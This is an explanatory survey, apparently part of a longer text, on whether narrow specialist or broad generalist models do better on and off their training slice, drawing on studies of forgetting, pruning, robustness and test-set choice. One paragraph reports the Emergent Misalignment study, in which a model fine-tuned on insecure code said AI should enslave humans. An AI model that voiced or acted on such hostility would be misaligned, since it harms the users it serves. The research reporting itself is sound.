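In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. They made two specialists by fine-tuning the model on chemistry questions paired with answers but no worked reasoning. For one they updated every layer, and for the other only selected layers near the bottom and top of the network. Each specialist then wrote worked answers, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model, the student. Higher scores are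 better.

| Model | Chemistry tasks in the training data | Other chemistry | Reasoning, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Specialist, all layers | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Specialist, selected layers | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Student of the all-layer specialist | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Student of the selected-layer specialist | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

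Full fine-tuning tripled the score on the chemistry tasks. No general model scored nearly as high, including one from the same family with four times as many parameters, which scored 25.4. But the specialist lost 8.6 points on reasoning, mathematics and coding, and became slightly worse at other chemistry tasks. Updating only selected layers avoided these losses but gave only about a quarter of the gain.

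The trade-off was worse for physics. Full fine-tuning raised the physics score only from 90.2 to 90.7 and lowered the score outside physics from 42.2 to 16.3. For translation between English and eight languages with little available text, it raised the score from 29.5 to 35.9 and lowered the score outside translation to 6.9. But a large gain on the slice doesn't always require severe forgetting. Updating selected layers gave nearly the same translation score, 35.7, and kept the score outside translation at 39.1.

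Tu and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. In chemistry, making the penalty ten times stronger raised the outside score from 30.0 to 36.1 but lowered the score on the trained tasks from 39.4 to 22.4. Even with the strongest penalty, the model did worse on both scores than it did when they updated selected layers.

Some of the apparent loss of ability after tuning may arise because the tuned model rarely writes out its reasoning. When prompted for worked answers, the original model produced a properly formed chain of reasoning 88% of the time, averaging about 2,500 words, while the fully tuned chemistry specialist did so 9% of the time, averaging 233 words. Training on answers without reasoning would naturally have this effect.

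The students largely inherited their teachers' strengths and weaknesses. Across 27 pairs of scores, the rank correlation between specialist and student was 0.96. So if a developer trains specialists first, a specialist's forgetting can spread to the final model through the text the specialist writes. DeepSeek's approach may be less exposed to this problem, because its specialists train with reinforcement learning on reasoning and each one teaches mainly its own domain. Forgetting is also milder after short training. In Kumaresan's experiment, the science specialist's loss on code rose only from 2.09 to 2.17.

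### Cutting a wide model down

A developer who needs only one skill may want a smaller model instead of a retrained one of the same size. *Pruning* removes parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues compared it with training a small network from scratch and with distilling a large network into a small one.

Their first test used handwritten digits, and the slice was the even digits. The wide network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits. To prune it, they estimated how much removing each neuron would change the loss on even digits, removed the neurons with the least effect, and trained the remainder further. They also tried a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights toward zero together, so that whole neurons can be removed. For a given final size, both kinds of pruning reached 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than distillation or training from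 scratch. The other two methods could not consistently reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

The second test was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and trained the result on Python. With size and amount of Python held equal, the pruned model had a lower loss than small models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. They call this result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the wide model, so it supports pruning for developers who already have one.

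Pruning neurons at random worked about as well as pruning those that seemed least important, once the model had trained on Python for a while. The skills were apparently spread across the network rather than confined to a set of "Python neurons", and the surviving weights were a good starting point whichever neurons were removed.

This makes pruning less dependable for removing unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues took networks trained on two separate families of parity tasks and pruned as much as they could without losing the ability to do one family. A little more training could often bring back part of the other. When they trained with the penalty on whole neurons before pruning, the second family did not come back in the networks they examined. They did not test the pruned digit and Python models on anything outside the slice, so it is unclear how narrow those models had become.

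## How do the two kinds of model do outside the slice?

A specialist that matches a generalist on the specialist's slice can still be the worse choice if some inputs will come from outside it. Comparing the two on outside data takes some care, because a model that does better on its own data usually does better on other data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) introduced effective robustness, a measure that accounts for this in image recognition.

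### Measuring robustness

Taori and colleagues compared about 200 models on the standard ImageNet test and on tests with different kinds of pictures. Models with higher accuracy on the standard test also tended to have higher accuracy on the others, closely enough to fit a line. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − the accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy

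Suppose that the line predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.8 times the in-distribution accuracy, minus 4 points.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted elsewhere | Actual elsewhere | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Wide | 80% | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| Better narrow | 90% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |

The last two models both score 68% on the outside data. The better narrow model reached that score by improving on its own data, while the wide model reached it by losing less accuracy when the data changed. A user who only cares about the outside data has no reason to prefer either one. A model can also have high effective robustness and low accuracy. For example, it might score 50% on its own data and 44% on the outside data, which is 8 points above the 36% that the line predicts.

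Most of the techniques for making models robust that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, and even that left most of the drop in accuracy. In MRI, Lin and Heckel similarly found greater effective robustness in models trained on varied scans. (Researchers later revised the measure, because models trained on different data don't share an obvious in-distribution test.)

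### Where CLIP's robustness came from

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, showed a much larger effect. It was trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the ImageNet test. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%.

CLIP's broad data was one of several possible reasons for its robustness. CLIP was also trained on far more images, learned from captions instead of category labels, and used a different training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the text that had accompanied many ImageNet photographs on Flickr and trained a CLIP-style model on those photographs and their text. This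 model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

Adding sources doesn't always help, however. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of captioned images and on combinations of them. No collection was best for every kind of change in the test pictures. Models trained on a combination were often less robust than a model trained on the best single collection, because the other data diluted that collection's effect. For instance, if one source gave 8 points of effective robustness on sketches and another gave 2, a mixture would tend to score between the two. A mixture is therefore safer unless the developer knows which change to expect, in which case one well-chosen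 source may do better.

### Camera traps

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that quantity matters more than diversity. They trained a network first on general pictures and then on 129,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested how well it identified 182 animal species. The in-distribution test used photographs that the same cameras took on other days, and the out-of-distribution test used photographs from other cameras. The score gives each species equal weight, however rare it is.

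They varied the first stage and kept the second the same. For each version of the first stage, they tried several network designs and lengths of fine-tuning, then compared the resulting lines.

| Change to the first stage | Held fixed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| From 150,000 images down to 5,000 | 1,000 classes | fell until it was about the same as with no first stage |
| 1,000 labels merged into 232 | the images | slightly lower |
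| 1,000 labels merged into 5 | the images | lower, but above no first stage |
| Only animals, or only objects | about 600,000 images | about the same |
| Four times as many classes, with fewer images of each | 60,000 images | the same |
| 4, 8 or 12 subtypes within each class | total images and labels | the same |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | 150,000 images | much lower |
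| Realistic generated pictures instead of photographs | 150,000 images | about the same |

A first training stage of only 25,000 images, about a fifth the size of the second stage, made the networks much more robust than training on wildlife photographs alone. Training on pictures of objects helped as much as training on pictures of animals, even though the task was to identify animals. Animals in the background of the object pictures are unlikely to explain this, because only about 1% of the images that experts had relabelled contained both an animal and an object.

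More data helped greatly between 5,000 and 150,000 images, but apparently not beyond about a million. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models first trained on between 15 million and 400 million images, and these fell on the same line as models first trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million.

### Reconciling the image results

The three studies changed different things. Fang and colleagues compared ImageNet with the much more varied web, and Nguyen and colleagues compared whole collections. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly changed the variety of subjects within one collection of photographs. When they used fractals instead of photographs, robustness did fall.

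They also measured robustness after fine-tuning every network on the same wildlife photographs. CLIP models pre-trained on two different web collections could differ in robustness when used directly, but they fell on the same line after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow slice can apparently remove differences in robustness that came from pre-training.

The choice of test may matter most. A web collection contains many drawings, so a model trained on it has already seen images like those in a sketch test. Few general collections contain many images like an infrared camera's night-time pictures of a badger, so a first stage of general training probably helps there by teaching visual features that can be learned from any natural pictures. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that once the training pictures are varied enough, making them more like the final task adds little further robustness.

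A newer paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), supports this explanation for sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated part of a web collection into natural photographs and artistic renditions, such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came from training on those styles. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but they were part of CLIP's training data. This means that much of a wide model's advantage outside the slice is on kinds of data it was trained on.

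The benefit also varies by task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that on fMoW, a dataset of satellite images, a general first stage gave no extra effective robustness after fine-tuning.

### How wide can the range be?

A simpler task lets researchers widen the training distribution by exact amounts. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained transformers on straight lines, y = c₀ + c₁x. The model receives up to 40 example points and a new x, and must predict the matching y. The points have no noise, so any two different points determine the line, and the standard method, least squares, gives the exact answer however large the numbers are.

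Naim and colleagues drew the inputs x and the coefficients c₀ and c₁ uniformly from −a to a, written U(−a, a), and trained one model each for a = 1, 5, 10 and 100. They tested all four with inputs from U(−1, 1) and coefficients from U(−σ, σ). The table gives average squared errors, and its last row is the expected error of a model that always answers zero.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
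|---|---|---|---|
| U(−1, 1) | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| U(−5, 5) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| U(−10, 10) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| U(−100, 100) | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The narrowest model was nearly perfect on its own range but lost most of its advantage over always answering zero when the coefficients were ten times as large. Training with a = 5 or 10 kept errors fairly low over a much wider range but raised them on the original slice. There, the a = 10 model's error was about 14,000 times the narrowest model's and nearly a third of the error from always answering zero. All the models had the same size and training procedure, so those trained on wider ranges saw far fewer examples from the original slice.

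With a = 100, the model did far worse than always answering zero at every scale tested, even though all were within its training range. Naim and colleagues caution against treating this as a failure to generalise, because widening the range so much also greatly increases the size and variance of the training answers.

The average squared answer in training is a²/3 + a⁴/9, which is 78 for a = 5, about 1,140 for a = 10 and about 11 million for a = 100. On the original slice, each of these three models has an error between 0.01% and 0.02% of its average squared answer. The model with the widest range is therefore about as accurate as the others relative to the answers it trained on, but an error that is negligible for answers in the thousands is very large when the right answer is 0.5. The test cases are also rare in its training, where only one input in 100 falls between −1 and 1, so training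 on the average loss put little pressure on the model to do well on them, as with a rare slice in a mixture.

Widening the range also didn't teach the models a method that works at every scale. If a model had learned least squares, multiplying all the example values of y by ten would multiply its prediction by ten. In the models trained on U(−1, 1), predictions grew more slowly than that. One cause is a step called final normalization, which limits the size of the numbers the model uses to produce its answer. Retraining the model without that step didn't fix the problem, and its error at σ = 10 rose from 27.1 to 36.0.

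Another possible cause is *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to weight each earlier item. When the new x could be up to nine times outside the training range, attention in the first layer became so concentrated that the model was effectively using fewer than two items from its input. But training models with less concentrated attention did not solve the problem either.

Training on only the parts of the problem worked much worse than training on the full range. A model trained only on constants (y = c₀) and lines through the origin (y = c₁x) had an error of 0.11 on ordinary lines with σ = 1, compared with 0.000009 for the model trained on ordinary lines. Its training data had no examples that combined the parts, unlike the data Michaud and colleagues used to train networks on parity tasks.

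### More instructions or more examples of each?

In language models, the outside data may be an instruction that the model has never followed. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, using rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, the rule "an → ot" turns "banana" into "botana" by replacing the first "an". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples in total and tested them on rules absent from the training data. Each rule is like a very small slice, so the experiment shows whether it is better to divide a fixed number of examples among more slices or to include more examples from each.

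Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, whereas models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came sharply at around 400 rules. Below this number, the models presumably learned the individual rules instead of the general procedure for applying a rule.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too similar. In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on rules whose strings had a strict pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups or mirror images. They then tested the models on rules with looser patterns or no pattern. Models trained on one type of pattern had zero accuracy on these tests, and combining repeated letters with repeated groups didn't help. Models trained on all three types had high accuracy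 with 5,000 rules but zero accuracy with 500.

Variety in the strings also reduced the number of rules the models needed. When the part to be replaced always appeared once in the training strings, a model trained on 1,000 rules was right 41% of the time on strings where that part appeared between 1 and 20 times. When the number of appearances varied in training, a model trained on 1,000 rules was right 94% of the time. With 200 rules, accuracy was zero either way.

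In the wildlife experiments, by contrast, having more classes and fewer images of each made no difference. Increasing the number of rules far beyond 1,000 also made little difference. Both results would make sense if a model needs a minimum amount of variety and the image collections already had it.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) later tried the idea on programming in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen, two language models already trained on a lot of code. Each run used 20,000 examples, some of them programming exercises and the rest general instructions from a collection called Alpaca. Scores are the average percentage of programming problems solved across two benchmarks and stricter versions of both.

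| Code examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Replacing a tenth of the code examples with general instructions worked best for both models, and the advantage mostly shrank as more code was replaced. (In the 16,000 row, the two models have identical results on all four tests, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.) Wide training usually loses when total data is matched, as it was here. But these models had already learned to program, and they may have had little left to learn from the last few thousand exercises. The test problems also came from outside the training exercises, so a broader ability to follow instructions could help.

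But the gains are modest. DeepSeek-Coder trained on the best mixture solved ten more of the 164 problems in one benchmark, HumanEval, and scored almost the same on the other, MBPP (75.4 against 75.7). The tables include no margins of error. Replacing 1,000 of the 75,000 training examples raised the average score from 66.4 to 68.1, but replacing 15,000 with a mixture of general instructions and reasoning problems lowered it to 65.9.

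### Broad or targeted practice?

More recent experiments compare training mixtures for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models to answer questions about very long texts. A *harness* is the software around a language model that controls what the model reads and which tools it can use. Their harness keeps the long text outside the model. The model writes short programs to search the text and send pieces of it to other calls of the same model.

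They trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of either one task or six, for up to 1,000 steps in each case. They then tested it on longer versions of the training tasks and on tasks about other subjects. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Trained on | Longer GraphWalks | Longer LongBench Pro | Longer OOLONG-Pairs | Questions about spam | Finding similar mathematics problems |
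|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| GraphWalks | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| LongBench Pro | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| All six short tasks | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The model trained on six tasks did at least as well as each specialist on a longer version of the specialist's own task, although it divided its training among all six. The differences are only 0.01 to 0.03 on tests of 20 to 115 questions, so they are best treated as ties. The six-task model's lead over the specialists is somewhat larger on the two other tasks. One of its six training tasks used the same kind of question as the spam test, which probably helped.

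The harness mattered as much as the training mixture. When the researchers trained the same model on the same six tasks but gave it the whole text at once, it scored 0.08 on the longer GraphWalks test instead of 0.98. They think this is because the harness turns a long, unfamiliar task into a series of short, familiar ones. Each call can then be close to in-distribution even when the whole task is not. Using such a harness is an alternative to widening the training data.

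They then compared three training mixtures on harder benchmarks. The first was the six short tasks. The second was a *targeted* set of artificial tasks, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed after studying separate examples from each benchmark. These tasks differed from the benchmarks in content but required similar strategies. The third was a *broad* set from 17 families of tasks, including the original six. The table covers the six benchmarks that were not in the broad set.

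| Training mixture | LongReason | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.6 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Six short tasks | 74.9 | 17.6 | 27.1 |
| Targeted set | 69.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| Broad set | 83.1 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

On average, the broad and targeted sets were about equally good. The broad set's small lead comes entirely from LongReason, a test of reasoning over long texts, and the targeted set was ahead by about two points on the rest. The targeted set's designer had studied the benchmarks, so this suggests that broad training can largely make up for not knowing the test in advance. But this fairly weak model also learned some basic habits from all three mixtures, such as submitting an answer before it ran out of turns, and it might have learned these from almost any practice.

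A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, had less to gain from such habits. Training on the six short tasks raised its average across all eight harder benchmarks from 46.1 to 48.5, while training on the targeted set raised it to 52.9. The researchers did not train this model on the broad set, so we don't know whether the broad set would still match the targeted one for a more capable model.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves open

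When a developer fine-tunes a model on one slice, the loss depends only on the model's behavior on that slice. Two models that behave identically there have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on where training started and how the model's parameters are connected.

The sensor from the theory section gives a small example. A wide model with slice labels uses a multiplier of 0.2 for slice A and 0.8 for slice B. Suppose the quantity in A begins to vary more, so that A's best multiplier rises to 0.5, and the developer fine-tunes on A alone. If the model stores the two multipliers separately, B's stays at 0.8. But if it stores A's multiplier and the difference between the two (0.6), fine-tuning changes only the first number, so B's multiplier rises to 1.1 and B's error rises from 0.80 to 1.25. Both versions fit the fine-tuning data equally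 well.

A large language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the slice. The best-known example is from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the answers contained security flaws and did not tell the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

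Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for vulnerable code to use in a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so narrowness alone does not explain the result. Narrow training left behaviour elsewhere free to change, but how it changed depended on what the examples implied about the assistant giving the answers.

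Researchers at OpenAI later found that the effect is easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

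## How does the test set decide the winner?

A narrow model and a wide model can swap places without any change to either one, because the ranking also depends on the test. In the sensor example, the specialist for slice A has an average error of 0.20 on A and 2.60 on B. The wide model, trained on equal parts of both, has errors of 0.488 and 0.872. If a fraction s of the test comes from A, their errors on the whole test are

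specialist: 0.20s + 2.60(1 − s)

wide model: 0.488s + 0.872(1 − s)

The A specialist's error is 0.288 lower on A and 1.728 higher on B. The gap on B is six times as large, so the A specialist wins only if more than six sevenths of the test set, about 86%, comes from A. By the same calculation, the B specialist wins only if more than 69% comes from B.

| Share of the test from A | A specialist | B specialist | Wide model, equal shares | Wide model, same shares as the test |
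|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.360 | 0.785 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| 50% | 1.400 | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.440 | 0.665 | 0.526 | 0.385 |

The last column shows that the A specialist wins at 90% only because the wide model was trained on different shares from those in the test. With unlimited data, a model fitted to a mixture has the lowest error that any single multiplier can reach on that mixture, so neither specialist can beat it on a test with the same shares.

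The specialist wins when its slice makes up more than d/(g + d) of the test set, where g is the specialist's lead on that slice and d is the wide model's lead elsewhere. Lin and Heckel's knee specialist led their 13-dataset model by 0.001 on knees and trailed it by 0.020 on brains, so the break-even point is a test set with 95% knees. But they report scores to three decimals, and with a lead this small on knees, rounding alone could move that point anywhere from about 90% to 100%.

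### Whose home test is it?

Chen and colleagues sort the tests used in research on training mixtures for language models by how they relate to the training data. A test can match the training mixture, cover only some of its slices, or come from outside it. A matched test checks most directly whether training achieved its objective. A test on some of the slices can show gains on a particular target, but the result depends on the choice of slices. Outside tests come closest to measuring generalisation, but they are the hardest to compare between papers because researchers define slices differently. A test that looks similar to the training data can still differ from it in source, format or style.

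Since these labels depend on the model as well as the test, a different test matches each model's training data, new knee scans for the knee specialist and the full mixture for the wide model. The two tests measure different things. Apple's BETR models similarly changed rank between the ten benchmarks that guided the choice of training text and 39 others.

The choice of test can also affect training. Many methods for choosing a mixture look for the shares that give the lowest loss on a validation set, a set of examples reserved for such choices. Chen and colleagues warn that if the validation set is biased, these methods choose a mixture that works poorly elsewhere. If the sensor's validation set were 90% A, the method would choose a multiplier of about 0.38. The error would then be 0.95 instead of 0.68 for users whose inputs come equally from A and B.

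### Old tasks and fresh ones

Even within one narrow subject, the model that does best on the training tasks may not do best on new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to learn weighted sums from examples in the input. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model received up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and predicted each sum from the examples before it. Each model trained on a fixed pool of tasks, and the researchers varied the pool's size from model to model.

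They could calculate the best possible predictor for each kind of test. If every task comes from the pool, the best method, called the *pool predictor* here, is to average the weights of all the tasks in the pool, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples better. If the weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the best method is *ridge regression*, which fits weights to the examples and shrinks them toward zero to allow for noise.

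A case with one weight shows how the methods differ. Suppose the pool contains only the weights −1 and 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and every example happens to have an input of 1 and no error. The table shows the weight each method would estimate.

| True weight | Pool predictor, 1 example | Ridge, 1 example | Pool predictor, 10 examples | Ridge, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 0.999 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
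| 0.4 (not in the pool) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The pool predictor is nearly perfect after a single example when the task comes from the pool. On a fresh task, more examples only bring it closer to the nearest weight in the pool, while ridge regression approaches the right answer.

With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the pool predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on fresh ones. With larger pools, its predictions moved toward ridge regression, and it did much better than the pool predictor on fresh tasks but slightly worse on the training tasks. A developer who tested only on new examples of the training tasks would have seen this change as a small failure.

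Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the model more like the pool predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the pool predictor would still have had a lower training loss there. The threshold only about doubled each time they doubled the number of weights in each task, from 8 to 16 to 32, although covering the possibilities then takes far more tasks.

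When a smaller transformer trained on a pool with fewer tasks than its threshold, its predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The best time to stop training would therefore depend on the test, as in Lin and Heckel's *distributional overfitting*. Making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed to pass the threshold, so extra capacity did not always help on fresh tasks.

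The fresh tasks, which the researchers call "fundamentally new", come from the same bell-shaped distribution as the pool. The experiment therefore shows that a model can go beyond the particular tasks it has seen, but not that it could handle tasks of a different kind. Raventós and colleagues leave open how the result carries over to language.

### When a program writes the problems

A slice can have less obvious boundaries than an anatomy or a language. "Integration problems" sounds like a single subject, but Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, showed that it contains very different slices depending on how a program generates the problems. They trained transformers to find the integral of a function as a formula, and they produced the training problems in three ways:

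- *Forward* generation writes a random function and asks SymPy, a computer algebra program, to integrate it. It discards the functions that SymPy can't solve.
- *Backward* generation writes a random function and differentiates it, which is always possible. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function the answer.
- Generation *by parts* uses the rule for integrating a product to work out new integrals from ones already in the collection.

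Forward generation tends to give short problems (19 symbols on average) with long answers (50 symbols). Backward generation tends to give long problems (70 symbols) with short answers (21 symbols). The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, where a problem counts as solved if any of the model's 50 proposed answers was right.

| Trained on | Tested on forward | Tested on backward | Tested on by parts |
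|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

On new problems from their own generator, both specialists seem to have almost mastered integration. But the forward model solves only about one in six backward problems, and the backward model solves just over a quarter of forward problems, failing on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Lample and Charton explain that the backward model learns that integration shortens expressions, which is usually false for forward problems.

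The model trained on all three matches the backward specialist on backward problems and trails the forward specialist by 1.9 points on forward problems. With 5,000 test problems, that gap is probably too large to be due to chance. When each model could give only one answer, the gap was 4.5 points. Even so, the forward specialist would win a test that combined forward and backward problems only if at least about 98% of them were forward.

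The choice of generator also decides whether the network beats the algebra program SymPy. On backward problems, SymPy solves about 30% and the network solves 99.7%. On forward problems, SymPy scores 100%, because the generator kept only problems that SymPy had solved, and the network scores 94.3%. Lample and Charton also compared the network with Mathematica, a commercial program, on 500 backward problems. The network solved 99.6%, and Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. They left out forward problems because an algebra program had already solved them all, which is a fair reason, but backward problems are not a neutral sample of the integrals that people need to solve either.

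Even scores on new problems from the same generator are open to a further objection. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that these generators produce training and test expressions that are far too similar, some differing in little more than their coefficients. Splitting such a collection at random may not produce an independent test set.

### Which matrices prepare a model for others?

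Models don't always fail on problems from a generator they weren't trained on. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained networks to calculate the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers with matching entries on either side of its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along certain directions.

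The obvious way to generate such a matrix is to draw each entry independently, which gives a *Wigner matrix*. Charton also built matrices whose eigenvalues followed a uniform, Gaussian (a bell curve) or Laplace (a sharper peak with more extreme values) distribution, or were all positive. The table shows the percentage of matrices for which a network's answer was within 2%. In all its test sets, the eigenvalues have the same overall spread as those of the original Wigner matrices.

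| Trained on | Wigner | Positive | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner | 100 | 0 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Wigner, many scales | 98 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 53 |
| Wigner and positive | 99 | 99 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Wigner and Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Laplace | 99 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gaussian, uniform and Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A developer who tested only on Wigner matrices would find almost no difference among the six networks, since all scored at least 98%. On the other tests, the Wigner specialist did badly and the Laplace specialist did nearly as well as the networks trained on mixtures.

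How much a second type of matrix in the training data helped depended on the type. Adding positive matrices to the Wigner ones let the network handle positive matrices but barely changed its scores on the other three tests, whereas adding Laplace matrices let it solve all of them. The Wigner specialist was also sensitive to scale, and its accuracy fell to 26% on Wigner matrices whose entries varied just 10% more than in training.

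In a follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), Charton tested seven distributions and found that models trained on Wigner matrices performed worst on other kinds of matrices. He notes that Gaussian and Laplace distributions allow very large eigenvalues, while the Wigner distribution limits their size. He also argues that these networks cannot be interpolating between memorized examples, because they score perfectly on positive matrices.

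But the positive matrices may have been less new to the Laplace network than "out-of-distribution" suggests. If a five-by-five matrix has five independent Laplace eigenvalues, the chance that all are positive is 1 in 32, so about 3% of the Laplace training matrices would have been positive. A Wigner matrix can have all positive eigenvalues only if its five diagonal entries are positive, which already has a 1-in-32 chance, and its other entries must meet further conditions. Positive matrices were therefore practically absent from the Wigner training data.

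### One reference test or several?

Effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues first defined it, compares a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data with the accuracy predicted from a single in-distribution test. This works when all the models were trained on the same kind of data. If they weren't, the reference test is in-distribution for some models and not for others.

Suppose model X is trained on collection X and model Y on collection Y. Each scores 80% on its own collection, 70% on the other one, and 65% on the same outside test.

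| Reference test | Model X's drop to the outside test | Model Y's drop to the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Collection X | 80 − 65 = 15 points | 70 − 65 = 5 points |
| Collection Y | 70 − 65 = 5 points | 80 − 65 = 15 points |

Models X and Y do equally well on the outside test, but each looks more robust when the other's collection is the reference. Its score on that reference is lower than its score on familiar data, so its drop on the outside test looks smaller.

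Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in practice in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used a newer version of the ImageNet test as the outside data. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test made from YFCC.

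Their correction is to predict outside accuracy from both reference tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the predicted outside accuracy z satisfies

logit(z) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Shi and colleagues fitted a, b and c to more than 100 models in each comparison, including models trained on combinations of the two collections. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four outside tests that include sketches and artistic renditions.

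| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

LAION is a widely used collection of captioned web images. When a second reference was used alongside ImageNet accuracy, the apparent advantage of the models trained on LAION disappeared and the predictions became far more accurate. On artistic renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among the models in that comparison, while the two references together explained 98%.

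Some of this improvement is automatic. Shi and colleagues fitted the formula to the same models they then judged, and a high score on the LAION test could partly just indicate that a model was trained on LAION. The downloaded models they left out of the fit are a better check. For the CLIP models in this group that were trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on artistic renditions.

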